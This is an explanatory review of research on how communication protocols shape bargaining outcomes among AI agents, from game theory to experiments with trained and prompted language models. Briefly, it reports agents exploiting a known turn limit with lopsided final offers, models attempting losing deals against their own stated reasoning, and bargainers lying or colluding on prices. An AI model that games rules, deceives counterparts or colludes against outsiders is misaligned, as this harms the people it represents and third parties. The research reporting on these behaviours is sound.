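# How communication protocols shape cooperation among AI agents in simulated bargaining games

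## Bargaining games and communication protocols

Bargaining is how parties settle on a deal when they all prefer some deal to none but disagree about which one. No deal takes effect unless all of them consent. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) describes it as a mixture of common and conflicting interests. When the bargainers are AI agents, meaning programs that choose their own offers and messages in pursuit of a goal, researchers mostly study them in simulated games. The experimenter knows what every outcome is worth to each side, and can therefore calculate the total gain from a deal and how it was divided.

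The agents exchange offers and messages under a communication protocol, a set of rules that determines who can send what to whom, when they can send it, and whether it is binding. The same two agents can reach quite different deals, or no deal, depending on which rules the designer chooses.

### A seller, a buyer and one item

Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of $40 and a buyer values it at $80. Each knows only its own figure. If they trade at price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so any price between $40 and $80 leaves both better off.

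A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. In this game it is $40 for the seller and $80 for the buyer. The disagreement payoff is what a party gets without a deal, which is zero for each side here. The surplus is the two parties' total gain from making a deal rather than not. It is $40 at any price, because raising the price by a dollar only moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller. Each side gains $20 at a price of $60, while at $75 the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $5.

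If the buyer valued the item at only $30, there would be no surplus to share and both sides should walk away. Neither side knows at the start whether a surplus exists. The game in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) allows both cases, so an agent has to find out whether a deal is possible while negotiating its terms.

The agents can communicate through binding offers and cheap talk. A binding offer takes effect if the other side accepts it, so if the seller formally offers $65 and the buyer accepts, they trade at $65. Cheap talk is any message that costs nothing to send, commits nobody and cannot be checked when it is sent, a definition that goes back to *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987). For example, the seller can falsely write "I can't go below $55" at no cost and still accept $45 a moment later.

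Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs but can have a large indirect effect, because people respond to it. If the buyer believes the $55 claim and raises its offer from $50 to $60, the seller gains $10. How truthful such talk can be depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

Experimenters also have a practical reason to separate offers from other messages. Bergemann and colleagues note that when agents converse freely, a price they mention might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and software cannot score the negotiation without knowing which. Their agents therefore make offers through one command and send text through another.

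### Dividing several kinds of item

When agents bargain over the price of a single item, they can only split a fixed surplus. If there are several kinds of item, and the agents value them differently, they can also increase the total surplus. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses such a game, in which two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own hidden value for each kind of item, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

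In one game, the pool held 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. The agents could send only proposals, each listing what the proposer wanted for itself.

| Turn | Proposer | Asks for | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 peppers, 4 cherries, 4 strawberries | invalid | invalid | – |
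| 2 | B | 4 peppers, 2 cherries | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | 3 peppers, 4 cherries | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4 peppers, 1 cherry | 37 | 35 | 72 |

The opening proposal was for more strawberries than existed. The final one gave A 37 points and B 35. B gave up one cherry between its first and second proposals, which lowered its own score by 3 points but raised A's by 7, so a concession can increase the combined score.

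The largest possible total was 77, with every cherry going to A and the strawberry to B. Peppers don't affect the total because both agents value them equally. The agents reached a total of 72, an efficiency of about 94%, where efficiency is the joint gain achieved as a share of the largest possible joint gain. No other division would have given either agent more without giving the other less. For example, if A takes one pepper and all the cherries, the total rises to 77, but A gets 43 points and B gets 34, one fewer than B got in the agreed division.

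### The choices that make up a protocol

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) defines a negotiation protocol as the set of rules that govern the interaction, including which messages an agent can send, to whom, and at what stage. This is still the usual definition. The paper distinguishes the protocol from what is being negotiated and from how the agents decide. The designer of a market controls the protocol but often can't control which agents take part or how they behave.

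A protocol in this sense is more than a technical standard for carrying messages. Two such standards are now common: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, observe that these specify how messages travel and leave open whether the resulting deal is efficient or fair. Somebody still has to settle the following:

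- What form do messages take? Agents may send formal offers, free text, strings of arbitrary symbols, or a combination.
- In what order do agents take turns? One side has to open, and in some protocols only one side may make offers.
- When does the negotiation end? There may be a cap on messages, which the agents may or may not know about.
- How much does the protocol disclose? Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, compared telling agents nothing about the other side, telling them only whether a profitable price exists, and telling them both exact figures.
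- What do agents remember? Erdogan and colleagues gave their bargainers the whole public conversation at every turn, whereas the agents of Cao and colleagues received only the other side's latest message and proposal. If the same agents negotiate several times, they may also carry memories from one negotiation to the next.
- Whose consent does a deal need? Two bargainers must both agree. In a larger group the rules may ask for unanimity or for a majority vote.
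- Who enforces the rules? Software can block an illegal offer before it reaches the other side. Cao and colleagues instead let agents accept impossible proposals and then paid both of them nothing.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain contracts using a protocol that lets agents attach free text to formal offers. A seller and a buyer take turns making offers, each of which specifies a quantity and a payment. If they don't reach a deal within ten turns, the surplus counts as zero.

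In theory, turn order and deadlines decide who gets the money. Suppose both sides know the $40 and $80 figures and care only about money, and the seller may make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller should ask for just under $80, since the buyer does better with a few cents than with nothing. Allowing more offers does not make the split more even if everyone knows which offer is last, because whoever makes it can reject every earlier offer and then demand the whole surplus. Osborne and Rubinstein set out this reasoning and add that people do not behave this way. Many human experiments end near an equal split or a two-thirds to one-third split, because people care about fairness and resent insulting offers.

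The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model has no last turn. The two sides take turns proposing for as long as they like, but a gain one turn later is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain now. Call the opener's share of the surplus *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer on the next turn and can then get *x*, which is worth δ*x* today. The opener therefore has to offer exactly δ*x*, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the opener gets about 53% of the surplus. In the $40/$80 game, that means a price of $61.05 if the seller opens and $58.95 if the buyer does. The advantage of going first approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

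The split also depends on patience. If the opener's fraction is δ₁ and the responder's is δ₂, the opener gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). An opener at 0.9 facing a responder at 0.8 gets 71%, but only 36% if the fractions are swapped. The right to make counteroffers matters even more, because if only one side can make offers, that side gets everything, however impatient it is.

AI agents' behavior partly matches this theory. Erdogan and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, bargain with both figures disclosed and a limit of two messages, enough for one offer and one reply. In the deals they made, sellers took an average of 97.3% of the surplus when they opened and 0.4% when the buyer did. With six messages, the opener still makes the last offer and in theory should still take everything, but sellers took 74.5% when they opened and 32.6% when the buyer did. Cao and colleagues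 found during training that, under a fixed limit of ten turns, an agent could stall and then make a lopsided final offer that the other had to accept. They then drew the limit at random, between 4 and 10 turns, so that no agent could know which offer was the last.

### The agents

Research on bargaining was purely theoretical for a long time. In 1950, John Nash used a few axioms to derive a rule for dividing a surplus, and Rubinstein's model followed three decades later. In the 1990s, computer scientists began writing negotiating programs with hand-coded rules for when to concede, and they later set such programs against each other in competitions. These programs exchanged structured offers rather than natural language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to bargain in English using 5,808 dialogues between people. Most experiments now use general-purpose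 language models, which can bargain well. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation courses, one of the leading language agents matched or beat trained business students. Language models have also traded on behalf of real people, as in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Two kinds of agent dominate the research. The first learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, typically the points the agent won in a game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing messages and actions from what it has seen. Over many games, training adjusts the policy toward choices that earned more reward. Cao and colleagues ran 64 million games, in 500,000 batches of 128. At each turn, the policy determined whether to accept, what to propose and which symbols to send. The agents began with no language, so the symbols could acquire meaning only through play.

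A prompted language model already has language and general knowledge, and the experimenter gives it written instructions for the game. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with older agents, for which programmers spelled out beliefs, goals and plans. In their bargaining experiments, Erdogan and colleagues use the prompt to give the model its role and its private figure, explain the rules, and instruct it to maximize its own payoff, adding that there is no extra reward for agreement or fairness. The model replies with a decision, a price, a public message and a short private explanation.

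However, instructions do not reliably control what a model does. In one of these games, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a buyer with a value of $41.40, tried to accept a price of $55. In its private explanation, it had calculated that it would lose $13.60 and concluded that it should reject the offer. The same model tried to accept a losing deal in 13 of 270 negotiations, and the game's software blocked every attempt. Bergemann and colleagues, who also report models accepting losing deals, attribute such failures to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

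The two kinds overlap, since Bergemann and colleagues also train language models by reinforcement learning. Researchers still use hand-written negotiators too. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine language models into a market alongside rule-based, optimizing and learned rivals, and applied the same checks on legal moves to all of them.

Agents in the same game can differ in four ways, and if an experiment changes two of them at once, it is hard to tell which one affected the outcome.

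Agents in a bargaining game can differ in model, reward, role and information. In self-play, copies of one model face each other, while in cross-play the models are different. Cao and colleagues write the reward as α*R*_A + β*R*_B, where *R*_A is the agent's own points and *R*_B the other's. A selfish agent has α = 1 and β = 0, while a prosocial agent, which also values the other's points, has both set to 1. An agent's role is buyer or seller, and opener or responder. The GPT-5.1 results show that role can be worth a lot of money. Agents can also have different information. For example, one may know both reservation prices while the other knows only its own.

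### Three meanings of a cooperative outcome

Researchers call an outcome cooperative when the agents reach a deal, when their joint gain is large, or when they share the gain evenly. A protocol can improve one of these while worsening another.

The deal rate is the easiest measure to calculate and probably the least informative. It counts a sale at $55 to a buyer who values the item at $41.40 as a success, and a sensible refusal as a failure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TERMS-Bench* that such aggregate figures hide where and why an agent went wrong.

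Efficiency measures joint gain. In the $40/$80 game, it provides no information beyond the rate of deals, because every deal creates the full $40. It becomes useful when there are several kinds of item, because two agents can agree every time and still give the cherries to the one who values them less.

For evenness, Erdogan and colleagues use a Nash score, which for a seller with cost *c*, a buyer with value *v* and a price *p* is

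4(*p* − *c*)(*v* − *p*) / (*v* − *c*)².

The score is 1 for an equal split of the surplus and 0 for no deal. In the $40/$80 game, a price of $60 scores 1, $50 scores 0.75, and $78 scores 0.19.

In their tests of Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, copies of the model bargained with up to six messages. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, they reached a deal 80% of the time, with an average Nash score of 0.89 for those deals. When they knew both exact figures, they always reached a deal, but the average score fell to 0.17. In the $40/$80 game, a single deal with that score would have a price of about $78.20 or $41.80. Most of the surplus went to the agent that opened, with sellers taking 98.7% when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. Disclosure thus made these agents more cooperative as measured by the rate of deals or joint gain, but much less cooperative as measured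 by how they shared the gain.

A large joint gain can also be divided unequally. If one agent values every item more than the other does, the division with the highest total gives that agent the entire pool, and two agents with prosocial rewards would have no reason to object. None of the three measures accounts for people outside the negotiation, either. Two sellers who agree to keep their prices high could score well on all three while their customers pay more.

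## Setting a benchmark and measuring what messages add

An efficiency of 84% may be poor or the best that any protocol allows, depending on what the agents want and know. To judge a protocol, experimenters need a benchmark for what its agents could have achieved, which game theory helps them set. They also need control experiments in which the same agents bargain without messages, so that they can measure what the messages add.

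Most of the theory is about finding equilibria. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who has information that a receiver needs to make a decision. Suppose a supplier knows next month's demand for a product, *t*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a shop has to decide how much to order. The shop wants to order exactly *t*, but the supplier wants it to order *t* + *b*, and both know the bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wants.

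Exact reports can't last here, because the supplier would add *b* to any figure the shop believed. If the shop subtracted *b* to compensate, the supplier would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise messages. If the shop recognizes just two messages, "low" and "high", a supplier facing weak demand can exaggerate only by saying "high", and may not want the large order that would follow. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

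Call the boundary between "low" and "high" *a*. A shop that hears "low" orders the midpoint of the lower interval, *a*/2, and a shop that hears "high" orders (1 + *a*)/2. A supplier whose demand is exactly *a* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise suppliers just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its ideal order therefore lies halfway between the two orders:

*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

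With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the shop orders either 0.15 or 0.65. A supplier with demand of 0.25 wants an order of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low". These two crude messages still remove almost two-thirds of the shop's average squared error.

A third message would not fit when the bias is 0.1. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the upper two of three intervals would be more than 0.4 and 0.8 long, together more than the whole range. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary between the two intervals reaches zero, and at that bias or higher, messages convey no information.

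Price bargaining is a harder case. In the $40/$80 game, the seller wants the buyer to believe its cost is higher, whatever the true cost is. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post regardless of ability, so the applicant's claims about ability are worthless. Agents who divide several kinds of item have more interests in common. An agent that cares mainly about cherries benefits if the other side knows it, because the two can then trade cherries for peppers. On this reasoning, messages about priorities should be more believable than messages about reservation prices, although an agent may still feign interest in peppers to get more for giving them up.

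### The most that private bargainers can gain

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple protocol in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

Let the cost *c* and the value *v* be independent, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One equilibrium has linear strategies: the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula comes from a trade-off. Given the buyer's strategy, the bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. Raising the ask *s* slightly adds half of the increase to the price whenever the bid is higher than *s*, which covers a range of 3/4 − *s*. But it also loses the deals where the bid was right at *s*, each of which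 was worth *s* − *c*. The two effects balance when

(3/4 − *s*)/2 = *s* − *c*, which gives *s* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The buyer shades its bid for the same reason, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If 1 stands for $100, the seller in the $40/$80 game asks for $51.67, the buyer bids $61.67, and they trade at $56.67. If the buyer's value were $60, it would bid $48.33, and they would miss a trade worth $20 in surplus.

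To find the efficiency, let *d* = *v* − *c*. For positive *d*, the probability density is 1 − *d*, so the average gain if every profitable pair traded would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64. The agents therefore achieve 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, even though only 56% of the profitable pairs trade, because the pairs that fail to trade have the least to gain.

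Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other protocol can do better in this uniform case. Their general theorem applies whenever the ranges of costs and values overlap and every figure within each range is possible. Under those conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium that secures every profitable trade unless an outsider subsidizes the bargainers or some agents have to take part at an expected loss.

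The theorem covers every protocol because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, however much conversation it allows, we can imagine a coordinator to whom each agent privately reports its figure, and who then plays that agent's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different figure, which is impossible in equilibrium. So it is enough to study protocols in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. In the uniform case, if every profitable trade went through, each side would need to receive the entire surplus on average to have no reason to lie. Together they would need twice the surplus that exists, leaving a shortfall of 1/6, which equals the average surplus from trade.

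Whoever runs the protocol may also want to profit from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who maximizes its own profit would allow a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. By the same integral, this rule achieves only half of the possible gains.

Since conversation is part of the protocol, adding it cannot raise equilibrium efficiency above 27/32 in the uniform case. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that it can still change what happens below that limit. A buyer who plays down its interest may get a better price, but it also risks the seller leaving. An eager buyer loses more than a lukewarm one if the seller leaves, so an expression of interest can be credible even though it weakens the buyer's position. Talk may also help agents settle on a good equilibrium. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for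 bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the sealed-price protocol has infinitely many equilibria in the uniform case, with efficiencies from the theoretical maximum down to zero.

The benchmark has to match the experiment. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had language models haggle over groceries in a version of the sealed-price game that allowed messages and several attempts. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. These ranges don't overlap, so a fixed price of $2.10 would suit every possible pair, and the right benchmark is a deal in 100% of negotiations. The agents made a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition, but refusing was never the correct choice.

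### What repetition makes possible

Agents who expect to meet again can support cooperation with threats. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) use a version in which both players get *R* = 3 if they cooperate and *P* = 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* = 5 and the cooperator gets *S* = 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and messages don't change this.

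Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and a point in the next round is worth a fraction δ of a point in this one. (δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.) Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Cooperating forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

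*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which means δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At that level, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. Below it, no threat can sustain permanent cooperation, because the worst punishment the other player can impose is to defect forever.

If players know which round is last, the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Since they will defect there anyway, neither can use that round to threaten punishment for a defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Lorè and colleagues ran ten rounds and didn't tell the agents how many there would be.

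If agents are patient enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection. Messages might help agents choose between the two. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the difficulty with two rival firms, where even a firm that intends to cheat benefits from saying "cut your output and I'll cut mine." They still suspect that such talk works, and note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices.

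### What the theory leaves open

Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender may as well send noise, which the receiver is right to ignore. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language, since listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. The same is probably true of language models. But agents that begin with arbitrary symbols have no usual meanings to start from, so a meaningless code is a realistic outcome of their training.

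Agents may also fail to play any equilibrium. People came fairly close to one in the eight sealed-price experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, where they captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly in line with the linear strategies. But Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk gained more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's maximum, and they infer that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Language models can depart from theory in odder ways. Without messages, two of the four small models that Lorè and colleagues tested mostly alternated between their two actions, even in a game where one action was always better.

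An efficiency above the theoretical maximum may therefore mean that some agents are being candid even when it lowers their own payoff, and is not necessarily a calculation error. Their candor raises the total payoff, but it may not be what the people they represent wanted.

### Measuring the outcome

The $40/$80 game shows why no single number is enough.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Efficiency | Nash score | Seller's advantage |
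|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $60 | $20 | $20 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Deal at $50 | $10 | $30 | 100% | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Deal at $78 | $38 | $2 | 100% | 0.19 | +0.9 |
| Deal at $85 | $45 | −$5 | 100% | −0.56 | +1.25 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0% | 0 | – |

At $50, the Nash score is 4 × (80 − 50) × (50 − 40) / (80 − 40)² = 1,200/1,600 = 0.75. A price of $70 would have the same score, because the score doesn't depend on which side got the larger share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore also report the seller's advantage, the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which the table gives as a fraction of the surplus. Its average can hide unequal splits. If half of the deals heavily favor the seller and half favor the buyer equally heavily, the average is zero.

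An agreement rate can be interpreted only if experimenters report profitable and unprofitable pairs separately. A higher rate is better among profitable pairs, though even the best equilibrium of the uniform game yields at most 56%. The correct rate for unprofitable pairs is zero.

Averages of the Nash score often count failed negotiations as zero, which can hide the agreement rate. When Erdogan and colleagues tested Grok 4.7, agents who knew only that a profitable price existed averaged 0.71. That average could come from deals in 80% of negotiations with a score of 0.89 each, or from a 77-to-23 split of the surplus in every negotiation.

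Average efficiency depends on how experimenters weight each negotiation. If agents secure a $40 surplus in one negotiation and miss a $2 surplus in another, their average efficiency is 50% when both count equally, though they have captured 95% of the total surplus. Erdogan and colleagues weight negotiations equally in trade and bargaining, but weight auctions by the gains at stake.

They also score the best proposal either agent made, provided it would have left neither worse off than no deal. The difference between that score and the final one helps show where the negotiation failed. If an agent offered $60 in the $40/$80 game but the two settled on $50, the gap is 0.25, and the pair moved away from an even split that one of them had found. If neither agent proposed anything near $60, the problem was in the search for proposals.

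Theoretical bargaining models include a cost of delay, which most experiments leave out. If each turn shrinks the surplus by 10%, a $40 surplus is worth only $26.24 to agents who agree on the fifth turn. When both sides in the grocery game had only a rough idea of the other's limit, copies of Qwen3.5-9B needed an average of 2.3 simultaneous offers per side and copies of Claude Opus 4.7 needed 4.8, though their deal rates were almost the same. If the surplus had shrunk by 10% each turn, the Qwen pairs would have kept roughly 87% of it and the Claude pairs 67%.

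**Losing deals.** The $85 sale in the table has an efficiency of 100%, although the buyer loses $5. Experimenters therefore have to count losing deals separately, along with attempts at them that the software blocked. The Nash score is valid only for pairs with a surplus. If a buyer who values the item at $30 pays $35 to a seller whose cost is $40, both lose $5, but the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the formula gives a perfect score of 1.

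**Payoffs of outsiders.** Suppose two sellers each have one item that costs them $40, and two buyers value an item at $80 and $60. At a competitive price of $50, both buyers buy, and the sellers gain $20 in total and the buyers $40. If the sellers agree to charge $75, only one buyer buys, and the sellers gain $35 and the buyers $5. A score that covered only the negotiation between the sellers would improve. Computing everyone's payoff with and without the messages, including the payoffs of people who never sent one, would also capture the buyers' loss.

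### Controls

The basic control removes the messages and keeps everything else. How to do this depends on the agent. Cao and colleagues filled a closed channel with a fixed dummy symbol, so that their neural networks received input of the same shape but with no information in it. They wanted this comparison because when two agents both value their combined points, one can take everything it has a use for and the total may still be high. Such pairs achieved 95% of the best joint reward without communication, so a score in the nineties would have been poor evidence that their messages worked.

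Formal offers in a bargaining game also reveal something about the sender, so a "no messages" condition needs to specify whether offers count as messages. To measure what free text adds, the experimenter should remove the text and keep the offers.

A difference between messages and silence may still be unrelated to the messages' content, because any extra words in a prompt can change a language model's behavior. Lorè and colleagues therefore inserted unrelated text, both plain and formatted as if it came from the partner. If unrelated text works as well as real messages, the agents are responding to the presence of text.

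*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) combines several controls in one game. Two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a limited common stock, each for its own private projects. Each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their orders simultaneously. If the orders together exceed the stock, both agents get nothing. Efficiency was much higher with messages, but agents still often missed the best joint plan.

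To check that the planning problem itself wasn't too hard, Yao and colleagues gave a single agent all the information from both sides and asked it to find the best plan. They kept only scenarios that every model in the study solved this way on one attempt. When two agents then fail on the same scenario, the failure must come from the interaction. This filter limits the results to problems that are easy for one agent, and a single success doesn't prove that a model would solve the problem every time.

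The agents might also fail because they never tell each other what matters. Yao and colleagues checked this by showing both agents the complete list of projects before they started talking, so any remaining shortfall can't be due to missing information. But performance with full information isn't an upper limit, because each agent can also see how much it can demand, and the agents may then share less evenly, as in the Grok 4.7 results. Showing them the list also changes how they receive the information, and a model may give more weight to a fact in its instructions than to the same fact in a message from its partner.

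Finally, messages can help just by picking one of several acceptable plans. Farrell and Rabin discuss two friends who want to spend the evening together but disagree over whether to go to the opera or a fight. If they meet, one gets 2 points and the other gets 1; otherwise both get nothing. If they choose independently at random, they meet half of the time and average 0.75 points each. If a coin toss decides for both, they always meet and average 1.5. Two agents who average 1.5 after a long discussion have therefore done no better than they would have by tossing a coin.

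In the corresponding control, software picks a plan at random and announces it to both agents. This is useful in games like the one with the common stock, where each scenario has several equally good joint plans. Picking from all plans that fit the stock shows how much of the benefit comes from avoiding collisions. Picking only from the best plans shows how well the agents carry out a good plan once they have it.

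Simpler precautions matter too. Yao and colleagues played each configuration twice, swapping which agent spoke first, and varied the names of the materials in case a name such as "gold" might bias a model's choices.

### Testing whether messages carry information

Experimenters can train a probe classifier to find out what messages contain, which better outcomes alone don't show. The classifier is a separate program that predicts something hidden, such as an agent's values, from the messages, either alone or combined with other public information. If it beats a suitable baseline, the messages contain information about what it predicts.

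Accurately predicting a deal from the agents' messages is evidence of communication only if the prediction is less accurate without them. Cao and colleagues trained probes to predict the division that their agents accepted, using the messages and the pool of items. For selfish agents, the probe was right 94% of the time whether or not the messages were blanked out, because these agents asked for everything on every turn. For agents that valued each other's points, the messages raised accuracy from 57% to 80%.

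A successful probe shows that a trained classifier can find the information, but not that the other agent uses it. To test that, experimenters have to change the message and see whether the agent's behavior changes. In the $40/$80 game, they could save a negotiation just after the seller writes "I can't go below $55", replace the figure with $45, and compare the buyer's next offer in the two versions.

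Lorè and colleagues did this systematically with repeated games. They replayed recorded histories, changed only the latest message, and read off the probability that the model assigned to each action. There were seven versions:

- the partner's real message
- the agent's own message, presented as the partner's
- the partner's message, presented as the agent's own
- the agent's own message
- unrelated text
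- unrelated text in the format of a partner's message
- no message

Comparing the partner's real message with unrelated text in the same format isolates the effect of the content. Comparing the two kinds of unrelated text isolates the effect of the format, and swapping the labels shows whether it matters who seems to be speaking. The content made a large difference to how steadily Qwen 2.5 7B agents behaved, but for Falcon 3 7B, unrelated text had about as much effect as a real message.

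This replay measures only the immediate effect of one message. If messages work by gradually building a shared history, the measured effect will be too small or absent. Granite 3.3 8B behaved far more steadily over whole games with messages than without, yet its latest message had almost no effect in the replay. The alternative is to change the message and replay the rest of the game, but this takes more computation and makes it harder to tell which step mattered.

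### How far to trust a language model as judge

Researchers often ask another language model to read the transcripts and answer questions that have no obvious formula, such as whether an agent abandoned an agreement or made a misleading claim. Yao and colleagues labeled all 2,880 rounds of their experiment this way and compared the labels with human ones on 40 rounds.

Yao and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was modest, at about 0.40 or higher for every label except one, which had 0.30. The judge found an abandoned agreement in about 17% of rounds. If a human applied the label equally often, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that the two agreed on 83% of rounds, and a judge that never applied the label would agree with the human just as often. A sample of 40 rounds would also contain only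 about seven abandoned agreements, so the kappa estimate is rough. Yao and colleagues sensibly take their main results from payoffs and orders, which software can compute, and use the labels only to suggest explanations.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.2, the whole transcript and both reservation prices, and asked it to rate honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpfulness against the agent's own interest). Knowing the prices makes it easier to spot a false figure, mostly by comparing numbers, and a program could do much of this checking. Deciding whether a true statement was misleading still takes judgment. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models whose bargaining it rated, so a preference for its own style could have affected the comparison between models.

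Judges are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how common something is, because an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The error may change if a protocol makes agents write shorter or more formal messages, so experimenters should check a sample of the judge's labels against human labels under each protocol they compare.

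## Choosing the form of the messages

Agents can bargain through binding offers, invented symbols, numbers or free text, and a protocol can combine several of these. These forms get their meaning from different sources. A formal offer of four peppers has a meaning from the start because the software will carry it out if the other side accepts. Free text takes its meaning from ordinary language. An invented symbol has no meaning until two agents have learned to use it with each other.

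### Binding offers and invented symbols

Much of the later work on this choice builds on the pepper-and-cherry game of Cao and colleagues. Each game started with a pool of up to five of each kind of item, and each agent had a hidden value from 0 to 10 for each kind. Agent A always moved first. At every turn an agent decided whether to accept, made a proposal, and produced a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. If neither agent accepted by the random turn limit, both got nothing.

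In the experiment's four channel settings, agents could see each other's proposals, each other's symbols, both, or neither. Proposals were binding in all four, so an agent that could see only symbols still committed itself to the other side's latest proposal when it accepted. The settings therefore differ both in the form of the messages and in whether agents can see the terms of a deal before accepting it.

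The agents learned by REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. After each game, it changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(choice),

where *R* is the reward, *b* is a running average of past rewards, and the last term is the direction that makes the agent's choice more likely. If the average is 0.5 and an agent earns 0.7, every choice it made in that game becomes slightly more likely, including its symbols. A small bonus for randomness kept the agents experimenting.

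A code is hard to learn this way because the agents start close to the meaningless equilibrium described earlier, in which neither agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

The table gives the pair's combined points as a fraction of the best possible total, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Reward | Offers only | Symbols only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
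| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents did no better with symbols than in silence, and both scores are close to what a pair gets when one agent takes everything. If each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, an agent that takes the whole pool gets an average of 5 points per item. Giving each item to the agent who values it more yields the best total, an average of about 6.82 points per item, so taking everything achieves about 73% of the best total. Cao and colleagues found that one agent did take all the items, and that the winner kept changing during training.

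Selfish agents that could see proposals divided the pool roughly evenly, and each got more than half of the points available to it. They also made concessions. The first agent ended up with 0.24 less than its opening proposal would have given it, and the second with 0.18 less.

It may be unrealistic to expect selfish agents to reach a score of 1. In the example game at the start, the pair reached 72 of a possible 77 points. They missed four points because B kept the cherry and one because A kept the strawberry. B would have lost a point by swapping the two, so a selfish B should refuse.

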